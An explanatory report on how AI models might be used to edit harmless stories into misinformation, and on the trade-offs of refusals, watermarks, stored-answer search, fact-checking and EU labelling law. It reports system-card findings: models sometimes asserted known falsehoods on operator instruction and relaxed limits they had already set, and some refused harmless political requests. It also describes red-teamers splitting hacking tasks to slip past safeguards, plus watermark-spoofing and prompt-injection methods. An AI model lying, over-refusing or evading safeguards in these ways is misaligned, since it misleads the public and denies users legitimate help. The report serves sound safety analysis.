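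The method may also work less well for misinformation than for biology. When GPT-5 Thinking gave an unsafe answer about biological risks, an automated grader rated the harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of cases, compared with 42.7% for o3. Leaving out details makes instructions less dangerous but doesn't necessarily make a false story less misleading. A notice that the bridge opens "later in May" would still keep people at home on 3 May and would be harder to disprove.

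### Tests that did include misinformation

Anthropic's election tests from April 2026 paired 300 harmful requests, including attempts to generate election misinformation, with 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, or about one mistake. Their scores fell to 94% and 90% in simulated conversations that imitated the step-by-step tactics of an influence operation. These conversations are closer to an indirect attack because the harmful purpose emerges gradually.

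Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, describes a test that comes closer still. The test has 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each, in which a simulated user gradually reveals a deceptive purpose. Some requests look like ordinary work, including editing copy. Graders count partial help towards a harmful result as harmful. In one case the model helped with legitimate messaging for a social media campaign but declined to write the posting schedule and account histories that would have made the accounts look independent.

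Anthropic's reviewers also found that the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. A separate honesty evaluation tested what the model did when an operator's standing instructions told it to assert something it knew to be false. It complied more often than recent Claude models if it judged the harm to be low. This finding is even more relevant to the footbridge example, because a wrong opening date would do very little harm.

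The simulated users in the influence tests eventually reveal that they mean to deceive, which the Tarnwick forger never has to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports progress on conversations in which no single message reveals a harmful purpose but the whole conversation can. Those tests concern self-harm and violence, where the signs are in what the user writes. In the bridge example, the information needed to recognise the misleading edit is on the council's website, not in the conversation.

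### Edits that are hard to judge

Suppose Tarnwick's council votes on Tuesday evening to postpone the opening to 10 May, and on Wednesday a resident asks a chatbot to correct the parish newsletter. The web still gives the old date. The same lookup that catches the forger would flag the correct date as false, and the chatbot might persuade the resident to print the wrong one.

A system could allow for this by asking the user about an edit that contradicts its sources, particularly when those sources are old. That helps the resident, but the forger can give the same answer the resident would.

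Other edits add nothing that anyone could look up. Changing "new footbridge" to "long-overdue footbridge" introduces an opinion that people in Tarnwick may dispute. A writer can also mislead by putting true sentences next to each other: "The council changed its engineer in March. The old bridge closed in April." Both statements may be correct even though the change of engineer had nothing to do with the closure. A claim-by-claim check would pass them, because the false part is the connection readers make.

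Wan and colleagues put claims of roughly this kind in their hardest group. The claims stayed close to a real article but shifted its logic or left out important context. Even without fabricated evidence, GPT-5 gave them an average believability score of 1.94, compared with 1.19 for open falsehoods.

Satire and fiction contain false claims on purpose. If a satirist asks for a story in which Tarnwick's mayor opens the bridge on 30 February, the model should write it even though all the new claims are false. But if fiction is exempt, forgers can claim to be writing fiction. Anthropic's reviewers found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor to framings that made a harmful request seem legitimate, such as a user presenting an extremist persona as an academic or historical exercise.

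Safety tests can wrongly penalise a model for transforming text. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI traced one poor safety score to requests to translate material that contained disallowed content, although translating it didn't break the company's rules. A test of editing requests could easily make the same mistake if it penalised a model for helping a journalist shorten a quotation from a propagandist.

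### What caution costs

Bianchi and Zou found Claude 2 harder to exploit than GPT-4, partly because it often refused to write about fictional presidents. Those refusals would have stopped some forgers, but also some people writing political thrillers. There are no counts to show how many harmless stories it refused for each attack it prevented.

Anthropic now measures both kinds of mistake. The table shows its results for single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The harmless prompts deal with sensitive subjects but are appropriate to answer. On Claude.ai, the company's consumer chatbot, the model also receives standing safety instructions.

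| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, without instructions | Harmless requests refused, without instructions | Harmful requests handled safely, Claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |

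The instructions made every model safer but also made it refuse more harmless requests. This trade-off varies a lot between models. On Claude.ai, Sonnet 5 refused over four times as many harmless requests as Fable 5.1 and still handled slightly fewer of the harmful ones safely. OpenAI likewise reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones and adding fewer needless caveats.

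Better training can therefore reduce both kinds of mistake when the harmful and harmless requests themselves differ. It can't do this for the forger and the clerk, whose requests may be identical. The overall rates combine many subjects, so they don't show how often a model refuses harmless news writing.

A refusal rate of 0.34% would mean about one refusal in 300 requests. Ordinary editing should be refused less often, because Anthropic measured that rate on sensitive prompts. People whose work is close to a filtered subject are refused more often. The earlier *Constitutional Classifiers* paper found that its filters blocked an extra 3.4% of chemistry-related queries, about nine times the increase across general traffic. For a misinformation filter, the people most affected would be journalists, satirists, press officers and fact-checkers.

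Models already refuse some harmless political requests. Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, built a benchmark of 8,400 prompts that look harmful but aren't, in seven languages and 12 categories, one of them political. In one example, a user asks for a humorous picture of a well-known politician that respects the politician's rights. Llama 2 7B and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 both refused, on the ground that the result might be disrespectful. These are small, fairly old models, and the benchmark deliberately collects prompts likely to cause refusals, so it is better evidence of the kind of mistake models make than of how often they make it.

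### What the model could do instead

Refusing the footbridge edit would delay the forger by only a few seconds. A refusal is more useful when the edit is long, for example when the forger would have to rework every local detail in a 600-word article.

Even then, a weaker model may be able to make the misleading edit. Anthropic's system card describes how testers from Trajectory Labs split hacking tasks into requests that Fable 5.1's rules allowed. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective, so the testers left it out. Six of the ten sessions produced no working attack, and the other four succeeded only with help from a less capable model. In one of those four, Fable 5.1 wrote several harmless components and the weaker model wrote the part that aimed them at the target. Adding the place name to a harmless invented news story similarly turns it into a false claim about a real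 place.

The model could also ask what the edit is for. An honest user then has to send one extra message, and the question may put off someone who hasn't prepared a lie, but it won't do much against someone who has. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did, and a forger who claims to work for the council is making that kind of claim. It may be more useful to ask about the facts, with a question such as "The council's website gives 3 May. Has the date changed?" The resident with the newsletter can answer this honestly, and the forger at least has to tell a specific lie, which goes into the provider's logs.

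The model could also make most of the edit but leave out the doubtful detail. It could move the story to Tarnwick, write "date to be confirmed" in place of the date, and tell the user to check with the council. This is close to the middle option in safe-completions. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a more conservative method, in which the model still refuses whenever it normally would, but its wording is steered towards explanations and constructive alternatives. A nearly complete notice is clearly better than a well-explained refusal for a clerk on a deadline, but the forger would also prefer it and could add "10 May" by hand.

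A visible label, such as "fictional example" above the story, helps a teacher whose worksheet might end up online by accident. But it protects readers only while it stays attached, and a forger who changes the name of a town can also delete the label without leaving a trace in the text. The model could make the story itself obviously fictional, for example by having a talking heron cut the ribbon. That would take more effort to remove, but it would also ruin the story for anyone who wanted a realistic exercise.

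Finally, the model could offer to keep the story in Marrowby. That would suit a novelist or a teacher, who may not care which town it is, but it would be useless to the clerk. The forger would still have a harmless story and two words to change.

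## Can the finished text be caught after it has been published?

The forged notice is now on a community page, and some people in Tarnwick believe their bridge opens on 10 May. Bianchi and Zou favoured two remedies, both of which apply at this stage. Chen and Shu had already described them in their 2023 survey. One is to recognise machine-written text, for example by a watermark, and tell readers where it came from. The other is automated fact-checking.

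Detection could show that a model wrote most of the notice, but someone would have to check the facts to find that the date is wrong.

### How a watermark gets into the words

A language model often has several good options for its next word, and a watermark influences which one it uses. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a simple way to do this. For each new token, the software takes three steps:

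1. It computes a number from the previous token and uses that number to start a random number generator.
2. It uses the generator to put a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary on a "green list" and the rest on a "red list".
3. It raises the model's scores for the green tokens by a fixed amount, then picks a token as usual.

The bonus is too small to change the outcome when one word is almost certain, such as "Obama" after "Barack", but it makes green words more frequent when many words would fit. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone who knows how the software makes the lists can rebuild them and count the green tokens without access to the model.

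Ordinary text of $T$ tokens should contain about $\gamma T$ green ones, with a variance of $T\gamma(1-\gamma)$. If the text actually contains $G$, the detector's score is the number of standard deviations by which $G$ exceeds that expectation:

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which text without a watermark should exceed about three times in 100,000. In one of their tests, 98.4% of watermarked texts of 200 tokens scored above it.

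A longer article about the bridge might have $T = 300$ tokens, with $\gamma = 0.25$. Chance would give an average of 75 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.5. If the article has 180, then $z = (180-75)/7.5 = 14$.

Now the forger replaces 12 single tokens. Each replacement can affect two tokens, itself and the next one, because the next token gets a different green list. If 24 tokens fall from 60% green to the chance rate of 25%, the article loses about 8.4 green tokens and $z$ is still about 12.9. Even if all 24 had been green and all became red, $z$ would be 10.8. Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimate that erasing the watermark from a long text requires changing roughly a quarter of its tokens.

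Short texts are a bigger problem for the detector than light edits. If a share $g$ of the tokens is green, the formula becomes

$$z = \frac{g-\gamma}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)}}\,\sqrt{T},$$

so the score grows only with the square root of the length. The footbridge notice has 40 words, or about 53 tokens. At 60% green it would score 5.9, and two changed words wouldn't bring it below 4. But names, dates and stock phrases leave a model little choice. If only 40% of the tokens were green, the notice would score 2.5, and the detector would need about 100 words to reach the threshold.

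### Blaming the model for somebody else's sentence

Kirchenbauer and colleagues wanted a watermark that survives editing, since otherwise anyone could remove it. As a result, a detector gives almost the same result for the Marrowby story and the forged notice. Someone who learns that the notice carries a company's watermark may conclude that the company's model got the date wrong.

*No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of false attribution "piggyback spoofing". The researchers generated watermarked text with two fairly small open-weight models, using three kinds of watermark, and had GPT-4 make the texts inaccurate by changing fewer than three words. With Kirchenbauer and colleagues' watermark on Llama 2 7B, 94% of the altered texts still scored above 4. The researchers read 100 of the altered texts and found that 92 were fluent and had inaccurate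 or opposite content. In one example, the changes gave a short biography of Alan Turing the wrong dates, nationality and field of study, and its score stayed at 5.98.

They also inserted offensive words at random places to test how many could be added before the detector stopped finding the watermark. The limit was typically 40 words in a 200-token text, and higher with sturdier watermarks.

Pang and colleagues conclude that a robust watermark can't prove authenticity by itself. They were mainly concerned about attackers who want people to find the watermark because it would embarrass a company. The Tarnwick forger doesn't want people to find it, but if they did, the forger could blame the false date on the AI, and the watermark would seem to support that excuse.

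A digital signature has the opposite weakness. It stops matching if a single character changes, so nobody can alter a signed text and pass it off as the model's own. But a forger who wants to hide the text's origin only has to change one character to make it as hard to trace as unsigned text.

### Marks that break when somebody edits the text

A watermark could avoid this dilemma by containing one pattern that survives edits and another that doesn't. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a watermark, called Cocktail. Each token helps carry both patterns, which have separate secret keys.

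In the robust pattern, a token's green list depends only on the token before it, so replacing one token disturbs two places at most. In the fragile pattern, the list depends on all the text so far, and one replacement disturbs everything after it. The detector computes a score for each, $z_r$ and $z_f$, and compares them with thresholds $\tau_r$ and $\tau_f$:

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{intact} & \text{if } z_r > \tau_r \text{ and } z_f > \tau_f,\\ \text{tampered} & \text{if } z_r > \tau_r \text{ and } z_f \le \tau_f,\\ \text{no watermark} & \text{if } z_r \le \tau_r. \end{cases}$$

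The footbridge story begins with the town's name, so replacing that name would break the fragile pattern almost from the start. Changing the last few words would leave most of the pattern in place. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest scoring the end of a text separately.

The watermark tests used news-like articles and long answers from two small open-weight models. Some tests imitated tampering by replacing 5% or 10% of the tokens at random, or by having another model reverse the text's sentiment. The forger's change of two words in 40 is also 5%. Other tests used paraphrasing software to check whether the mark survives rewording. The table gives the range of results across models and types of text, with thresholds that allow a 1% false alarm rate.

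| Watermark | Paraphrased texts that it still identified | Tampered texts that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Kirchenbauer and colleagues' green list | 78–86% | 2–23% |
| SynthID, from Google DeepMind | 85–91% | 3–13% |
| SIR, which ties the pattern to the text's meaning | 80–90% | 0–11% |
| Cocktail, equal weight on both patterns | 79–82% | 98–100% |
| Cocktail, four times the weight on the robust pattern | 83–92% | 90–99% |

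Cocktail's advantage in catching tampering is so large that the exact settings hardly matter. It also solves a problem with an earlier design, Bileve, which signs the model's tokens. Software that reads a published text may split it into different tokens from those the model produced, so Bileve's signature failed on 91% of unaltered texts. Cocktail works from the visible characters, after software has standardized spaces and lookalike letters.

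Other researchers, like Xie and colleagues with their alternating word lists, try to find which part of a text changed. *Anchor-ECC* (2026) builds error-correcting codes, normally used to find garbled data, into successive blocks of text. *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026) tries to find the tokens in an edited text that still carry the watermark. *DualGuard* (2025) aims to detect malicious insertions and trace their source. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) makes the watermark sensitive to changes in meaning and sentiment. That should help more against a smear than against a new opening date, which doesn't change the story's cheerful tone.

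A verdict of "tampered" would protect the company from blame for the date, but a clerk's honest correction would get the same verdict.

The verdict could also mislead if the forger had the same model make the edit. The model would mostly copy its earlier words, which leaves little room for a new watermark. The old fragile pattern would still break at the first changed word, so Cocktail would probably report tampering even though the company's own model wrote the false date.

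### The watermarks already in use

Google watermarks Gemini's text with SynthID, and Anthropic adopted a version of the same method in August 2026. The method chooses between possible next words using a secret key and the last few words, in place of an ordinary random number. It adds no bonus to any word, and averaged over many choices, each word is as likely as it would be without the mark. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says that light editing probably won't remove the mark completely. SynthID is one of the robust watermarks that Feng and colleagues found poor at revealing tampering.

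According to Anthropic, a detected mark shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point. It can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and it contains nothing about the user, so investigators can't use it to trace the notice to the forger's account. Anthropic also says the mark is weaker in short passages and in factual ones, and the footbridge notice is both short and factual.

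A watermark is also poor evidence that a text is false. Claude chooses every word when it translates an accurate newspaper article, so the translation carries a full watermark, but a lie typed by hand carries none. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that human writing may trigger the detector even if Claude has only proofread it, although Anthropic thinks a light correction will often leave too little to detect.

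Few people can check a text for the watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, police, news media and fact-checkers, so a resident of Tarnwick would have to ask one of them to check. The same page lists watermark support for models as old as Claude Opus 3, but the watermark may be unreliable in six of the older models if a developer changes the settings that control random word choice.

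Determined forgers can also evade watermarking. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, reports that a developer has already released a tool that he says removes Claude's watermark. A forger can instead run an open-weight model on their own computer without watermarking.

### Searching the provider's own records

A company that stores its models' answers can recognise them without a watermark. Krishna and colleagues proposed storing every answer and searching the collection for the closest match to a suspicious text (*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, 2023). The search compares meanings, so it can work even if someone has reworded the answer.

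The forged notice would be easy to match, and the search would also recover the original story, which no watermark contains. By comparing the two versions, investigators could see that the town and date had been changed. They would also learn that Ada Finch first appeared in a story about an invented town. Without that evidence, a fact-checker would struggle to prove that no such woman lives in Tarnwick.

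The table compares what the three methods would find, assuming the text is long enough for a watermark and the company still has the original answer.

| Published text | Robust watermark | Robust and fragile watermark | Search of stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Marrowby story as the model wrote it | Found | Intact | Exact match |
| The forger's version, edited by hand | Found | Tampered | Original about Marrowby, two words changed |
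| A clerk's correction to a model-written notice about Tarnwick | Found | Tampered | Original about Tarnwick, date changed |
| A false notice that somebody typed from scratch | Not found | No watermark | No match |

The forger's and the clerk's results differ only in the last column, because the forger started from a stand-in. If the forger had started from an accurate story about Tarnwick and changed the date, the results in the second and third rows would be the same, and somebody would have to ask the council which date is right.

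*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, notes that only the model's owner can run this kind of search. It also reports an experiment in which five rounds of paraphrasing reduced the method's accuracy by 75%. This weakness hardly matters if the forger changes only two words, but a more careful forger could use a small model to reword the whole notice several times.

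Storage is probably affordable. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate that language models generate about 30 trillion tokens a week. At four bytes per token, that is 120 terabytes of plain text a week, although an index for searching by meaning would need more space.

Privacy is a harder constraint. According to the survey, data-protection law may limit what companies can store, and the model's answers include private letters and replies to medical questions. The search also can't match an answer that the company has deleted or never kept. If the search were open to the public, a stranger could paste in a sentence to find out whether somebody had received it in a private chat.

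### Detectors that have no key

Companies such as Pangram sell software designed to recognise machine-written text without relying on a watermark or stored copies of a model's answers. It looks for patterns of phrasing, such as words that models overuse.

In 2023, Krishna and colleagues called such detectors "not useful in their current state", because simple paraphrasing defeated them. That judgement is too old to show how well today's products work. The forger has also paraphrased almost nothing, so a detector that recognises the Marrowby story should usually recognise the notice. The classifier that Pan and colleagues trained did worse on the reverse mixture, a person's article into which a model has inserted a false claim, and other detectors might too.

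As more honest writers use models to draft or polish their work, evidence of machine writing becomes less useful for deciding which texts to distrust.

### Checking the date itself

Automated fact-checkers do well on famous claims. In *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback*, Chen, Huang and Dhingra (2024) found that GPT-4o identified older false claims from the fact-checking site Snopes almost perfectly without searching the web. It did worse on claims that appeared after its training data ended, but Google search results largely restored its accuracy. However, claims that Snopes covers are unusually well documented, and the search results may include someone else's verdict on them.

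To make a harder test, the researchers took 431 new stories from NBC News and had GPT-4o insert believable errors. A fact-checking model then identified what revealed each story as false, and GPT-4o revised the story in response. After six rounds of revision and a manual check, they had 402 false stories, each paired with its true original.

The test used AUROC, on which guessing scores 50%. Without a search, GPT-4o scored 58.5% on the first versions and 48.8% on the final ones. With Google, it scored 93.1% and 86.1%, though the search results excluded NBC's coverage. People with access to Google also checked 100 of the final stories and were right 99% of the time. The evidence was apparently online, and the model sometimes failed to use it properly.

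In one case, much like the footbridge example, a false story put an Iranian election on Saturday instead of Friday and gave the wrong reason for earlier protests. The model noted both discrepancies in its written explanation, but when asked separately for a score, it rated the story's plausibility at 9.17 out of 10. A checker that reduces a whole article to one score can therefore pass it even after detecting a wrong date.

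These were 2024 models, and newer ones are better at searching and reasoning, but they still depend on what a search can find. If the council's page about the bridge is missing or out of date, someone has to telephone the council to check the claim.

Cost also limits checking. Huang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search to check the articles in *VEX-Bench*. A check cost about 17.9 cents on average, 12.4 times the 1.45 cents it cost to generate the article. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for articles by Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 for those by Grok 4.1 Fast. Web searches made up roughly two-thirds of the cost of checking.

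Eighteen cents is still very little to pay for checking a claim that a newsroom already suspects, but checking everything at that price becomes expensive. Indirect generation can widen the gap between the cost of producing false claims and the cost of checking them. Suppose a forger generates one story for 1.45 cents and uses a script to move it to 200 real towns, with a different date for each. Checking all 200 notices at the average price would cost about $36, nearly 2,500 times the cost of generating the story. (A 40-word notice should be cheaper to check than a typical article in the benchmark.) If the forger had instead posted one false claim about one town 200 times, a single check would cover all the copies.

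Some claims can't be confirmed or refuted from public sources. Huang and colleagues found that articles that looked like they would take more effort to verify also tended to contain more claims for which the agent couldn't find enough evidence. On their rating scale, only claims that need an expert or restricted data get the highest rating for verification effort.

Articles that started out true pose a different problem because most of their content is still correct. The agent found support for 25% to 83% of the claims in rewritten articles, depending on the rewriting method. At the top of that range, support was only 13.6 percentage points lower than for the originals. Someone who spot-checked a few claims in such an article could easily miss the altered one.

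Attackers can also target the model that checks the text. Wei and colleagues describe prompt injection, in which the text contains instructions that mislead this model, and warn that an agent's early mistake can carry over into its later steps.

Fact-checkers have to choose what to examine, and they give priority to claims that could do serious harm, so a notice about a footbridge would rank near the bottom. One phone call could disprove it, but probably nobody would make it until people turned up on 10 May and found the bridge already open.

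### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*, 2026) and creates two duties that affect text.

Companies that provide generative AI must by law mark its output in a form that software can read, so that others can detect it as artificially generated or manipulated. Anthropic introduced its watermark for this reason. The law gives systems already on the market when the requirement takes effect a transition period. Anthropic and about 190 other signatories have joined a voluntary code of practice on how to comply.

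People and organisations that use AI to generate or edit text have a separate duty to tell readers so if they publish it to inform the public about a matter of public interest. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that the Commission's draft guidelines interpreted "public interest" broadly enough to include public administration, so a notice about a council's bridge could well qualify. The duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text or it was under editorial control, and somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The draft interpreted that exception narrowly.

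Editing the text doesn't by itself remove either duty. The company must mark the Marrowby story when its model generates it, whatever happens later. The final guidelines cover both partly and fully generated text but exempt routine spelling and grammar corrections, according to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*. Changing a town and a date isn't a spelling correction, and 38 of the 40 words are still the model's. The forged notice therefore seems to be covered, although a court might decide differently about a largely rewritten article. The guidelines aren't binding, as Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* explains, but the Commission means them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules.

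The exception for human review probably doesn't cover an anonymous forger who reads the notice carefully before posting it, because the forger hasn't openly taken editorial responsibility. But a newspaper that used AI to prepare the same notice, and missed the error in its usual editing, could publish it without a label. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* says that media companies may rely on their existing editorial procedures to meet the exception. Propagandists who get articles past a real editor, as the Iranian operators did, may therefore reach readers without a label.

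The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, which might include a lone prankster in Tarnwick. The duty to disclose covers only how a text was made, so a forger could comply by adding "written with AI" and still leave the wrong date in the text.

Laws elsewhere differ on whether they cover text. CREATe mentions a similar California act that took effect on the same day as Article 50, and suggests that Claude's watermark may partly be a response to it. But the version passed in 2024 required marking for images, video and audio, not text. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, do cover text, and they forbid maliciously removing or tampering with the labels. That ban would apply to a forger who deleted the label from the Marrowby story, but not to one who left the label alone and changed only the town and the date.
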